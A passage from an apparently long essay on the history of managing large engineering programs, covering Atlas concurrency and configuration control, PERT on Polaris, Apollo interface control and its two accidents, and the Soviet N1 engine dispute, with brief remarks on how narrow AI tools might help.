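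Johnson thinks the forms were useful mainly because filling them in made managers check their data and admit their problems.

Cutting the number of reviews probably saved more time than any other change. In 1955 Schriever needed 38 approvals or concurrences from Air Force and Defense Department offices, and a contract for an industrial facility took 251 days on average. Gardner and Schriever got President Eisenhower to make ICBMs the top defense priority, then got most of the reviewing offices removed from the chain. By 1958 the same kind of contract took 43 days.

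### Missiles that did not match their drawings

Schriever coined the word "concurrency" for Groves's practice of overlapping research, production and construction. Concurrency made every design change expensive, because engineers who altered a component might also have to alter factory tools, finished missiles, launch sites and training courses.

Ramo-Wooldridge's staff made this worse because they preferred persuading contractors to sending them formal directives. As a result, many design changes came out of conversations that nobody wrote up. When Air Force officials negotiated the final contracts, they found that the official record did not match what the companies were building, and that there was no money to cover the difference.

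Flight tests began in 1957, and five of the first eight Atlas missiles failed. Ramo-Wooldridge had calculated that a missile with an even chance of working in wartime should succeed in 90 percent of tests under ideal conditions. Each subsystem could therefore fail only 2 or 3 percent of the time. With five subsystems that each work 98 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

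If each works only 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 59 percent. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were about 80 percent reliable, but in April 1960 one of Schriever's deputies put the true figure at 56 percent.

Several of the failures had nothing to do with rocket science. People at the launch site, at the contractors or in the Air Force had fixed a missile without recording the fix, so the missile on the pad was no longer the one in the drawings. The remedy was configuration control, a formal procedure that fixes the current design and allows changes only after people have reviewed their effects on other parts. It drew on the practice of Boeing, which had joined the Air Force's next missile program, Minuteman. In its developed form it worked like this:

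1. An engineer who wants a change submits it in writing, with an estimate of the cost and the delay.
2. A board with members from every affected organization looks for side effects. If a power supply goes from 5 volts to 7, for instance, everything that draws on it has to change too.
3. If the board approves, the government commits itself to paying, and the drawings, hardware and test procedures all change together. If it refuses, the contractor bears any cost.

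Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman and later moved to NASA, turned the procedure into a way of controlling budgets as well as designs. Minuteman was finished on time and on budget, and Johnson gives configuration control much of the credit. But Minuteman also burned solid fuel, so it had no liquid propellant to leak and no turbines to fail. The older liquid-fueled missiles are better evidence for configuration control. Under the improved procedures, they were more than 90 percent reliable as satellite launchers from the mid-1960s, although by then engineers had also learned from years of failures.

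Charles Terhune, Schriever's technical director, noticed another reason missiles needed so much procedure. Aircraft crews find faults and insist on repairs because they want to stay alive. Nobody rides in a missile, and Terhune saw "a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up". Narrow AI tools would be in a similar position, because a tool without goals of its own will report a fault in a neighboring part only if someone has assigned it that task.

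The program's speed was also partly due to earlier work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had developed Atlas's engines and some other systems almost to their final form before work on the three-engine version began. The magazine describes Titan and Minuteman as truer examples of systems engineering.

### PERT and the critical path

The Navy created its Special Projects Office in late 1955, under Admiral William Raborn, to build what became Polaris. The office tracked progress on wall charts of milestones and held weekly briefings. By 1958 its managers were unhappy with the charts. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) says that milestones such as "test" or "evaluate" had no definite end. A subsystem could also appear in good shape while a small delay inside it was about to hold up something vital.

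The office, its consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile contractor Lockheed developed a replacement called PERT, which later stood for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. PERT represents a program as a network of events joined by tasks. Polaris might need 5,000 events, so a computer would do the calculations.

For each task, an engineer gives three estimates of the time it will take: optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b). The expected time is

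t = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the estimates are 4, 6 and 14 weeks, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks. That is a week longer than the most likely time, because the task could finish up to eight weeks later than that but only two weeks earlier. PERT also estimates the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, as one-sixth of the gap between a and b, which here is about 1.7 weeks.

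The computer then adds up the times along every path through the network. In the Navy's example, the last event depends on two chains of tasks. The first should reach its next-to-last event in week 85 and needs 7 more weeks, so it should finish in week 92. The second should reach that point in week 74 and needs 10 more weeks, so it should finish in week 84. Since the program needs both, it should finish in week 92. The second chain could run 8 weeks late without delaying the end, and this margin is called slack.

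The critical path is the chain of tasks that has no slack. Any delay on it delays the whole program by the same amount, so managers know where to look first. In the example, the estimated chance of meeting the week 82 deadline under PERT was 5 percent. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand had developed a very similar technique, the Critical Path Method, in 1957.

The calculation tends to be too optimistic. Where several chains meet, it uses the longest expected time and ignores the chance that one of the others will turn out longer. Suppose two independent chains each have an even chance of finishing by week 10. The chance that both do is one in four, and with ten such chains it is about one in a thousand. The inputs are also guesses, as the Navy acknowledged in its report. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) found that project scheduling still lacked properly calibrated and validated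 probabilities more than fifty years later.

A more basic limit on using PERT for research is that somebody must be able to list the events. In early 1944, nobody at Los Alamos could have drawn the PERT network for implosion.

### Who used PERT?

The scheduling method PERT quickly became famous. When the first Polaris flew in 1960, the press gave PERT almost as much attention as the launch, and by 1964 there were nearly a thousand books and articles about it.

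The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, asked contractors' executives about the original system, and none said he had used its data. Many of them thought the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and suggested the program evaluators. The evaluators suggested the Navy's representatives at the factories, who said it must have been someone else. Laufer and Russell (2014) reprint the passage, along with Sapolsky's conclusion about the management system as a whole: "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed."

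He argued that the important thing was that certain people believed in it for a while. The computers and colored charts persuaded outsiders that Raborn's office had everything under control. The office won its fights for money and priority, and auditors and budget officials left it alone.

Robert Hamilton, who worked at the defense research organization MITRE, provides some independent support for this. He visited the Polaris office to see whether the Air Force should adopt PERT. In *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990), he recalls someone there telling him that PERT didn't help managers much, because they already knew their problems, but was exceptionally valuable for getting money from Congress.

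In contrast, PMI's *They wrote the book* cites a 1959 article in which Raborn credits PERT with saving a year. But the article came from PERT's developers and appeared before Polaris had flown. Raborn also had reason to praise PERT, because it was protecting his budget.

Charles Enright, Hamilton's colleague, gave a better reply in the same 1990 interview. He valued PERT because it forced people to think through which tasks depended on which. Hamilton agreed that it was most useful in planning and less so in control. Sapolsky's interviews don't rule this out, because he asked who had used the data. Engineers could have learned a lot from drawing a network even if they threw away every printout, just as Schriever's managers gained more from filling in the forms than from the charts. Sapolsky's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that PERT was used to manage Polaris from week to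 week, but weaker against the claim that it helped with planning.

Despite his finding, PERT was still useful to Polaris because it protected the program from interference. Schriever's 251 days show how valuable such protection was. Johnson reports that Schriever's control room and the word "concurrency" had a similar effect, because they gave his office an air of competence that discouraged close scrutiny.

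### What later managers kept

In the early 1960s the Defense Department ran trials of an extended version, PERT/COST, in the Army, Navy and Air Force to see which worked best. Hamilton's team at MITRE was still writing the criteria for judging the trials when the department announced that PERT/COST was a great success and required it on large programs. Program managers then looked for ingenious ways to get waivers.

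Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* (2010) that project management took a wrong turn in this period. In their account, the great projects of the 1940s and 1950s began with goals beyond what anyone could then do, and reached them by trying several solutions at once and revising them as they learned. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, wanted clear specifications at the start and approval at each phase. The Defense Department and NASA wrote that preference into their rules, and the Project Management Institute, founded in 1969, taught it more widely. The profession kept its methods of control but dropped the experimentation, which left it best suited to moderately new projects whose goals were already clear.

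The history of Atlas supports half of this. Schriever did develop backups and build before he knew what would work, and later textbooks did leave that out. But his engineers adopted configuration control themselves; McNamara didn't impose it on them. They needed it because undocumented changes were making their missiles fail, and for a time they lacked the record of past attempts that trial and error requires.

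Polaris is harder to classify. A passage from *Lost Roots*, reprinted by Acquisition Talk, groups the first ballistic missiles with the Manhattan Project as violations of the phased approach. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) later distinguished Polaris from Manhattan, using a theory of design based on how a project's existing knowledge is structured. Roughly, when established rules and existing modules largely determine how a design can continue, managers can concentrate on controlling the design process, as they did on Polaris. When each choice opens up very different possibilities, managers have to explore several at once, as Groves did on the Manhattan Project.

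The distinction suggests that PERT suited Polaris better than it would have suited the bomb, but it probably makes Polaris's goals look more settled than they were. A steering group that included Charles Stark Draper, the pioneer of inertial navigation, kept setting performance goals after the project was under way, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *people create high velocity outcomes*.

Laufer and Russell quote the management writer Russell Stout, who says PERT became popular because people reasoned that Polaris had used it and succeeded, so it must have helped. But the same reasoning would credit the program's colored charts, so it doesn't show that PERT helped. A government that wanted to reproduce Polaris with AI tools would find PERT the easiest part to automate, since it is already an algorithm. It would have more trouble reproducing Schriever's shortened chain of approvals,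 or the people who knew which events belonged in the PERT network.

Copying the methods can work, however. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* describes how Europe's first rocket organization, ELDO, adopted American management methods haphazardly and lacked the authority to apply them consistently. Its launcher was still failing in 1969. The European Space Agency, which replaced it, borrowed heavily from NASA and its contractors, adapted the methods to European conditions and did very well. But the new agency was also more unified than ELDO, so its success doesn't show how much the methods would have achieved without the authority to enforce them.

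## Apollo: making the parts fit, and two accidents

President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By then American astronauts had made only one flight, of 15 minutes. Robert Gilruth, who later directed NASA's spacecraft center in Houston, had told Kennedy that a landing might be possible but he wasn't sure. Gilruth recalled the conversation in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a record of a discussion among six of the program's leaders.

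Another of the six, Owen Morris, thought the biggest challenge was communication and coordination. He was used to small projects where he knew nearly everyone and could settle most things in person. On Apollo, he worked among tens of thousands of people, most of whom would never meet. To organize them, NASA relied largely on methods and some managers from the missile programs.

### The route came before the parts

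NASA had to choose a way to reach the Moon before anyone could divide the work. One option was to land a single large spacecraft and launch it straight back to Earth, which would have required either an enormous rocket or several launches and assembly in Earth orbit. In 1962 NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous instead. Three astronauts would fly to lunar orbit in a mother ship, the command and service module. Two would land in a smaller craft, the lunar module, and its upper half would bring them back to the mother ship for the journey home.

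This meant building two fairly separate machines. The lunar module needed no heat shield because it didn't have to survive a return through the Earth's atmosphere, and the command module needed no legs because it didn't have to land on the Moon. Engineers working on one could ignore most of the work on the other, as long as the two craft could dock.

The choice also disrupted work in progress. According to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*, North American Aviation had started on a command module that could not dock with anything. The company kept that version, Block I, for tests in Earth orbit and began a second version, Block II, for the Moon.

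Morris recalled that almost two years passed before NASA settled on a route to the Moon, and that engineers could define the spacecraft's parts in detail only afterward. The narrow jobs on Apollo therefore depended on a broad decision, which required comparing whole missions and weighing the size of the rocket against the danger of docking 240,000 miles from Earth.

| Part | Main contractor | NASA center in charge |
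|---|---|---|
| Saturn V rocket, first stage | Boeing | Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama |
| Second stage | North American | Marshall |
| Third stage | Douglas | Marshall |
| Rocket engines | Rocketdyne | Marshall |
| Instrument unit, which guided the rocket | IBM | Marshall |
| Command and service module | North American | Manned Spacecraft Center, Houston |
| Lunar module | Grumman | Manned Spacecraft Center |
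| Assembly, final tests and launch | Several | Kennedy Space Center, Florida |

More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo. In 1963 the centers hardly needed to coordinate from day to day, because each could work on its own modules.

### The same office in every center

George Mueller, who took over manned spaceflight at NASA headquarters that year, thought the centers were too independent and told Washington too little. To fix this, he set up five offices at headquarters, for program control (mainly costs and schedules), systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations, and each center then set up the same five (Bilstein, 1974, *The Saturn Management Concept*). People called the offices "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. A test manager in Washington now had a counterpart in Huntsville with the same duties, and the two could talk every day without going through their superiors.

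Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general from the Minuteman program, ran all of Apollo under Mueller. He could give orders directly to the Apollo manager at each center, although that manager also worked for the center's director.

NASA had earlier tried to hire help with integration, as the Air Force had done with Ramo-Wooldridge. James Webb, the head of NASA, gave General Electric a contract that included analyzing how the rocket and spacecraft fitted together. The centers didn't want a contractor telling them how to assemble their vehicles, and a General Electric manager remembered that people in Houston regarded his staff as "Headquarters spies". The Apollo manager there warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without an approved work order, whereas Ramo-Wooldridge had not needed permission to act. General Electric ended up mostly providing equipment for checking the spacecraft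 on the ground.

The centers preferred to settle their interfaces among themselves. In early 1967 they had eight joint panels and 24 sub-panels for this, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board, which investigated that year's fatal fire. Engineers from both sides of a boundary wrote an Interface Control Document that fixed what each side had to provide, and neither side could then change it alone. Marshall kept the master set of these documents. If a panel couldn't agree, the dispute went to a review board under Phillips.

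George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program from 1967, wrote in his introduction to *What Made Apollo a Success?* (NASA SP-287) that an interface should be simple enough for one person to understand fully. That person can then work out the effects of a change on either side. Only about a hundred wires joined the Saturn V to the spacecraft. Drexler's argument requires something close to this, a boundary so narrow that the person in charge of it can be ignorant of most of what lies beyond. But the designers had to make the boundary narrow, and they could do that only because they were free to move functions across it.

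NASA also intervened in how the contractors ran their own work. Marshall stationed a manager at each main plant, with a small staff and the authority to make some decisions on the spot. It forced Douglas to reorganize its Sacramento test site, which had reported to several divisions. North American's second stage had more problems. One test version broke apart under load in September 1965, and another exploded in May 1966, injuring several technicians. Marshall sent "Tiger Teams" to the factory and the test site, and Phillips said the contractor's performance fell below the program's minimum requirements.

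Formal reviews marked the main steps from design to launch. Senior engineers examined a design at a Preliminary Design Review and then a Critical Design Review before the manufacturer committed to it. A Flight Readiness Review came shortly before launch. By 1970, according to NASA's *Responsibilities and Operating Relationships*, Houston also had 40 to 50 subsystem managers, each following one part of the spacecraft from its first design to its flights.

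### Flying every stage at once

Von Braun's rocket engineers in Huntsville preferred to add one uncertainty at a time. They flew the first four Saturn I rockets with only the first stage working, and put a working upper stage on the fifth, in January 1964. Late in 1963, Mueller decided that the much larger Saturn V would have all three stages working on its first flight, with a real spacecraft on top. He brought this approach, called all-up testing, from Air Force missile work.

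It sounds reckless, but a small calculation shows its appeal. Suppose that each stage has an 80 percent chance of working the first time. The chance that all three work is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

so about half of such flights would fail somewhere. A flight with dummy upper stages, though, can only ever test the first stage. An all-up flight tests the first stage equally well, gets as far as testing the second 80 percent of the time, and reaches the third 64 percent of the time. It also tests how one working stage separates from the next. The price is that an early failure destroys the expensive upper stages, and that every stage has to be ready, and fit its neighbors, by the same date.

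The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, and everything important worked. On the second flight, in April 1968, a line to an igniter failed in one of the second stage's five engines. Because of crossed wires, the command to shut down that engine also shut down a healthy one. Bilstein counts the flight as useful because the second stage kept running on three engines, although the third stage later failed to restart in orbit. The third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December.

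All-up testing probably saved a year or more, but it can't have been enough on its own. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages on its first launch, and it failed. The Americans could risk testing so much at once in flight because they had already tested the pieces thoroughly on the ground.

### Components that were ready to install

Low called testing the single most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Engineers first tested one or a few examples of each design to show that it would work in every environment. Then they tested every item that would fly, to catch manufacturing mistakes. They checked each component before delivery, again before installation, then with its wiring, with neighboring systems, and finally in the complete spacecraft.

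In these tests, 5 percent of components failed when engineers shook them, and 10.3 percent failed when exposed to heat and cold. The components were finished and, apart from these tests, ready to go into a spacecraft. Low thought that if the same failures had happened in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first landing.

If 10.3 percent of components have a hidden fault, the chance that ten of them are all sound is 0.897¹⁰, or about one in three, and a spacecraft has far more than ten components. This calculation overstates the danger in flight, since a component that fails a severe test might survive a gentler mission, and many components had a backup. Even so, the fault rate is good evidence against relying on specialists to certify their own work, because competent companies under close supervision still delivered parts with loose solder joints.

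NASA's leaders disagreed about how closely to check contractors' work. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes von Braun's engineers taking apart each rocket's second stage when it arrived from North American, which nearly halted production. Webb told von Braun to stop, because NASA had to trust American industry. At the meeting to settle the matter, one of the engineers held up a rag that his colleagues had found inside a stage. NASA compromised by reserving 10 percent of its funding to maintain its own expertise and check the contractors.

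Engineers could use the vibration and heat tests to find a badly made part, but not to learn whether they had asked for the wrong part or written a test that left out the conditions the part would meet.

### From a request to a decision

Low presumed that any design change was undesirable, because it cast doubt on all earlier test and flight experience and could have effects its proposers hadn't foreseen. NASA therefore adopted configuration control from the missile programs and added a way to decide who should rule on each change request.

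Suppose that Douglas wants to move an electrical connector at the bottom of the Saturn V's third stage. Following the route that Bilstein describes, the request goes like this:

1. Douglas's engineers look up the interface documents to see what depends on the connector, and talk to the people affected.
2. The company submits an Engineering Change Proposal, and officials assess it.
3. If the connector mattered only inside the third stage, the control board for that stage could decide. But it plugs into North American's second stage, so the request goes up to the board for the whole Saturn V.
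4. If the change also affected the spacecraft, which belongs to Houston, a joint panel from the two centers would take it. Phillips's review board would decide if the panel could not.
5. After approval, NASA tells everyone affected and makes sure that they follow the new design.

The level at which a change is decided depends on how many organizations it affects, and even a tiny change can affect several. The spacecraft's control board examined a piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in the same technical detail as a new hatch.

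Between June 1967 and July 1969 this board met 90 times, or every eight or nine days. It considered 1,697 changes, approved 1,341 (79 percent) and rejected 356, even though its members believed that all changes were bad. According to Low, lower panels had already removed most of the requests, so the board saw only those that someone considered essential for safety.

Low chaired the board and made every final decision himself. The heads of Houston's technical departments and the contractors' program managers sat with him, and he heard from flight controllers, astronauts, doctors, scientists and engineers. He came to think that bringing these people together was more useful than the discipline the board was meant to impose. The procedure gathered specialized knowledge very efficiently, but Low still had to understand enough of it to make each decision.

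Configuration control was also expensive. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, praised its use on Apollo but warned that a project with less money might not be able to afford the same thoroughness.

Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* argues that such procedures worked because they reconciled four groups that wanted different things. Scientists valued new ideas, engineers wanted hardware that worked, managers wanted predictable costs, and military officers wanted speed. Scientists and engineers invented many of the methods, and managers and officers gradually took control of them. Change boards suited everyone because engineers could still propose improvements and managers could see the cost before agreeing.

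Low's board fits this description quite well. The scientists fit it least well, because people studying the Moon had little influence on Apollo's design. Until the end of 1964, the builders needed to know little about the science except how much room to leave for it. Johnson's scientists make more sense as the physicists and analysts who had shaped the missile programs.

If Johnson is right, the program should have been in most danger when one group got its way at the expense of the others or when people neglected the procedures, and we can test this against the two accidents.

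### The fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a Block I command module on top of an unfueled rocket at Kennedy. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. Many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire started, and the rising pressure held the inner hatch shut. The three men lost consciousness quickly and died from the toxic gases. Rescuers took about five minutes to open all the hatches.

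Investigators never identified for certain what started the fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc near the floor as the most likely cause. It also calls the test conditions extremely hazardous, although the organizations responsible for planning the test and for its safety had not classified it as hazardous.

NASA knew early on that pure oxygen was dangerous. It had ordered North American to use a pure oxygen atmosphere in August 1962, and the program's 1963 specifications required designers to minimize the resulting fire hazard throughout the spacecraft. A Senate committee, in the report excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), found no adequate explanation for the failure to see the risk. The only explanation it heard was that NASA officials thought they had removed everything that could start a fire.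 The committee blamed overconfidence after years of successful tests in pure oxygen.

When a requirement applies to every part, it can easily end up being no one's job. Different groups of engineers chose the atmosphere, laid the wiring, and put combustible materials in the cabin. NASA's specifications differed from North American's on which flammable materials could go in and where. The fire could not have happened without all of these together, but a specialist responsible for one of them could do good work without considering the combination.

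The safety procedures had a similar gap. A flow chart in the records of the Apollo 204 Review Board includes a hazard review by North American's safety office in Florida, followed by formal approval of hazardous operations. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, Kennedy did not take its usual precautions for dangerous tests because NASA had not considered this one dangerous. As a result, no fire or medical team stood by, and nobody had a procedure for rescuing a crew from a fire inside the cabin.

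Record-keeping was poor as well. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out. Engineers issued another 623 afterward, and 22 recent ones were missing from the configuration records on the day of the fire. The test team had received 209 pages of revised instructions at 5:30 the evening before. Nobody had completed and signed the list of problems to settle before the test, although officials had verbally agreed to go ahead.

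These lapses support Johnson, because the people responsible seem to have put the schedule ahead of the procedures. But the Review Board found that the late revision had not contributed to the accident. Perfect records would not have prevented it either, because someone would still have had to recognize that the oxygen, wiring and flammable materials listed in them were dangerous together.

NASA's reforms dealt with both problems. According to NASA (1968), the agency defined every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, strictly limited combustible materials in the cabin, and ordered a quick-opening hatch. It also set up flight safety offices, independent of the program offices, at headquarters and in the centers. By 1970 the systems engineering division in Houston was responsible for the program on nonmetallic materials, which were the most likely to burn.

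In August 1968, Phillips's office issued a directive that divided the work at the launch site between Houston and Kennedy in detail. Houston set the test requirements for its spacecraft and had to approve Kennedy's test plans in writing. It also had to approve Kennedy's criteria for deciding which operations were dangerous. Kennedy ran the tests, judged whether each procedure was safe, and controlled what went in and out of the cabin, using Houston's list of permitted items. The next crew flew in October 1968, and nine months later two astronauts landed on the Moon.

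### The wrong switch

Apollo 13 took off on April 11, 1970. Nearly 56 hours later, one of the two oxygen tanks in its service module failed and damaged the other. The tanks supplied oxygen to the crew and to the fuel cells that made electricity. The failure was traced to a voltage mismatch in which the switches on the tank's heater were rated for 28 volts, but the ground equipment at the launch site supplied 65.

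Each tank contained heaters, with two thermostatic switches meant to cut the power at about 80°F. In 1962 North American specified 28 volts for the heaters, the spacecraft's voltage. In 1965 it changed the specification to 65 volts because the launch site used a higher-voltage supply to pressurize the tanks faster. The same heater gives off (65/28)² ≈ 5.4 times as much heat at the higher voltage.

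Beech Aircraft, which made the tanks, did not ask its supplier for a different switch. The old one could safely interrupt a current at 30 volts, but at 65 volts an arc would form as the contacts began to separate, welding them together. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* calls this a serious oversight shared by NASA, North American and Beech. None of them noticed the mismatch in the documents or called for a test in which the switch had to open at the launch site's voltage.

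As with the kettle and the foreign socket, the switch and the power supply each worked as intended but were incompatible. The mismatch did no harm for years because engineers used the heaters only when a tank was nearly full of very cold oxygen, so the switches never had to open.

The tank's heater switches finally had to open because of a change in procedure, which the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* traces almost day by day. In October 1968, workers at North American left one bolt in place when they tried to lift out the shelf that held the tank, and the shelf dropped about two inches. The jolt may have displaced a loosely fitting tube inside the tank. During a practice countdown in March 1970, the launch team tried to empty the tank to about half, but it stayed 92 percent full.

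On March 27 engineers from Kennedy, Houston, North American and Beech discussed the problem in person and by telephone, and correctly suspected the loose tube. When the normal method failed again, they decided to boil the oxygen off with the heaters, which took eight hours. The test instructions allowed at least 65 volts and set no time limit, so the operators stayed within the rules.

The switches welded shut, and parts of the heater assembly may have reached 1,000°F. The heat ruined the insulation on nearby wires. A meter on the control panel would have shown that the current never stopped, but nobody used it to check the switches.

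Three days later the engineers filled the tank partway to see whether the loose tube would matter in flight, and it filled normally. Beech also tested how much energy a short circuit caused by the tube could release, and found that the amount was very small. Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged something else. Technical staff and managers, up to NASA headquarters, considered the evidence and left the tank where it was. Many of them did not know how long the heaters had been on, and those who did saw no danger in it.

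The Apollo 13 Review Board found that the launch team had followed the change control system when it changed the procedure, and had contacted the appropriate people. The board also concluded that the program's management controls had apparently been followed when the tank was developed. This time someone was responsible for the hazard, since NASA had a subsystem manager for this equipment. Engineers had also reexamined the service module's high-pressure oxygen system after the 1967 fire, but they missed what was wrong with the tank.

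Johnson's thesis explains much less here. The engineers all missed the same fact, that a 30-volt switch was on a 65-volt supply, and none of them would have wanted it there. No group had overruled another, and nobody had obviously put speed ahead of safety. A procedure that balances people's interests helps when they disagree, but these engineers had no disagreement to resolve.

A narrow AI tool might well have found that fact, because the task was to compare a rating in one company's documents with a voltage in another's. It would have needed both sets of documents and an instruction to compare them. The second mistake was harder to prevent, since everyone was investigating a real fault in the tube and their remedy caused the damage that led to the accident. The Review Board recommended that an expert with detailed knowledge of a subsystem take part in any critical decision about whether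 it can fly, and hear the full history of its faults.

### Bringing the crew home

The first readings after the explosion made so little sense that flight controllers suspected the instruments. The controllers had also received no alarm when the oxygen pressure rose abnormally just before the tank failed. A warning about low hydrogen pressure was already active, and the system could not sound a second alarm for the same group of tanks. An alarm might have helped the controllers understand what had happened, though it could not have saved the tank.

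With the service module failing, the astronauts moved into the lunar module. Its designers had meant it to keep two men alive for two days, but it now had to support three for about four. Controllers had three checklists for switching it on, and none fitted the situation. They picked out the necessary steps by page number and got the craft running in less than an hour. The lunar module's specialists happened to be on duty already for a scheduled inspection. At another time, assembling the full team would have taken at least half an hour.

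The lunar module's canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air would soon be used up. The command module had plenty, but its canisters were square and the lunar module's were round. The companies that built the two modules had each met their own requirements, but no one had planned for using one module's canisters in the other. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from materials the crew had on board, tested it, and told the crew how to make it. The carbon dioxide in the cabin then fell from the permitted limit to almost nothing.

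Other teams reversed the normal flow of power through a cable so that the lunar module could recharge the command module's batteries. They wrote a first version of the new reentry procedures within 12 hours, then spent two days refining it while backup astronauts tried the procedures in simulators. The crew received the procedures about a day before reentry.

The improvisation on Apollo 13 relied on methodical preparation. Most of the steps in the reentry procedures came from procedures that engineers had already written and tested, and an existing list for cutting the lunar module's power needed only small revisions. The flight controllers also had a great deal of practice at working together. Low describes how they had spent countless hours in simulations without knowing which emergency would come next.

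In April 1970 they had to arrange the pieces in an order that no plan contained. That required people who could see that the lunar module could serve as a lifeboat and that a charging cable could carry power in the opposite direction. The Review Board judged that nobody could prepare a procedure for every possible emergency. When the crew released the lunar module, it had enough electricity left for another four and a half hours.

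## The Soviet Moon rocket: similar skills, divided authority

The Manhattan Project, the American missile programs and Apollo all reached their goals. The Soviet attempt to land a cosmonaut on the Moon failed, although the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Its Moon rocket, the N1, flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and each flight ended before the second stage could be used. The government kept the program secret until August 1989, when an official newspaper put its cost at 4.5 billion rubles.

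The early successes relied on the R-7, an intercontinental missile with engines by Valentin Glushko. Sergei Korolev, who led the country's most prominent missile design bureau (roughly the Soviet equivalent of an aerospace company), used it to launch the first Sputniks. The armed forces wanted long-range missiles but had no use for a rocket big enough to reach the Moon. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, quotes a general who asked in September 1960 what military purpose a 75-ton spaceship would serve. Korolev's suggestions included a belt of hundreds of military satellites, and he admitted that some of his ideas might seem "somewhat fantastic".

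### A rocket before a mission

In June 1960 the Soviet government approved Korolev's plan for a very large rocket without deciding what it would carry. It did not commit to a Moon landing until August 3, 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did, according to Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Korolev had to press for that commitment. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* reports that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised him a landing program in March 1964, but by May Korolev was complaining that nothing had followed. Later that month NASA put a model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit, which alarmed Soviet officials more than any American schedule had.

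By then Korolev's engineers had spent two years on a rocket that would lift 75 tons into Earth orbit, but a Moon landing required 95. *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011), a memoir by one of Korolev's deputies, lists some of the ways they raised the payload. They added six engines to the first stage, for a total of 30, and chose a lower orbit. NASA had been working toward a landing since 1961, whereas Korolev had to adapt a rocket he had already begun.

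The state ran a separate program to fly two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. It used a different spacecraft and a different rocket, the Proton, which came from a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei.

### The engine dispute

Siddiqi argues that the Soviet defense industry worked less like a command economy than outsiders assumed. Design bureaus competed for contracts, exaggerated what they could deliver, and appealed to patrons in the Communist Party. The Military-Industrial Commission, which was supposed to coordinate them, knew a lot about missiles but little about spaceflight. It often approved several proposals for the same job for fear of offending a bureau's patron.

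Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. These propellants lift more for their weight, but the oxygen boils away unless it stays below about −183°C. Glushko wanted propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures and ignite on contact with each other. They are highly toxic, but they suit a missile that must stand ready to launch for long periods, and the armed forces were already buying engines that used them from him. He also wanted to avoid oxygen because his last attempt at a large single-chamber oxygen engine had repeatedly exploded on the test stand.

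In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks considering whether to use Korolev's fuel or Glushko's. Korolev calculated that his fuel cost about 80 rubles a ton and Glushko's 2,143, but Glushko argued that the equipment for keeping oxygen cold would cancel most of the savings. Glushko also cited newer American missiles as precedent, and Korolev cited the American Saturn rockets. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev.

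Glushko then refused to build the engines. Khrushchev tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed. On Apollo, Phillips's review board could end a technical argument, whereas Keldysh's commission could choose the N1's engine but could not make the country's most experienced engine designer work on it.

The job of building the N1's engines went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the main test site, so Kuznetsov got facilities late. Glushko and Chelomei proposed another Moon rocket, the UR-700, and the government funded it while more than 500 organizations were working on the N1. Officials dropped the UR-700 in 1968, but Chertok recalls that in June 1969 the minister responsible for rockets ordered Chelomei to design a version for Mars.

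A narrow AI tool has no goals of its own, so it could not refuse an assignment as Glushko did, but the ministry or company that owned it could still refuse.

The Moon program was also short of money. The armed forces largely controlled space spending and were trying to catch up with the United States in nuclear missiles. Andrei Grechko, who became defense minister in 1967, told an official who asked for help, "I am against flights to the moon." Yet when Chelomei and another designer, Mikhail Yangel, fought over the next generation of missiles, Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, could not choose between them and paid for both. Siddiqi estimates that this wasted billions of rubles.

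### Thirty engines and no test stand

Kuznetsov's engines used staged combustion, in which the gas that drives the fuel pumps then burns in the main chamber instead of escaping. They were very efficient, but the N1 needed so many because each produced only about 150 tons of thrust, compared with 690 for each of the five engines on the Saturn V's first stage.

Large numbers create an obvious risk. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that all 30 work is

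0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

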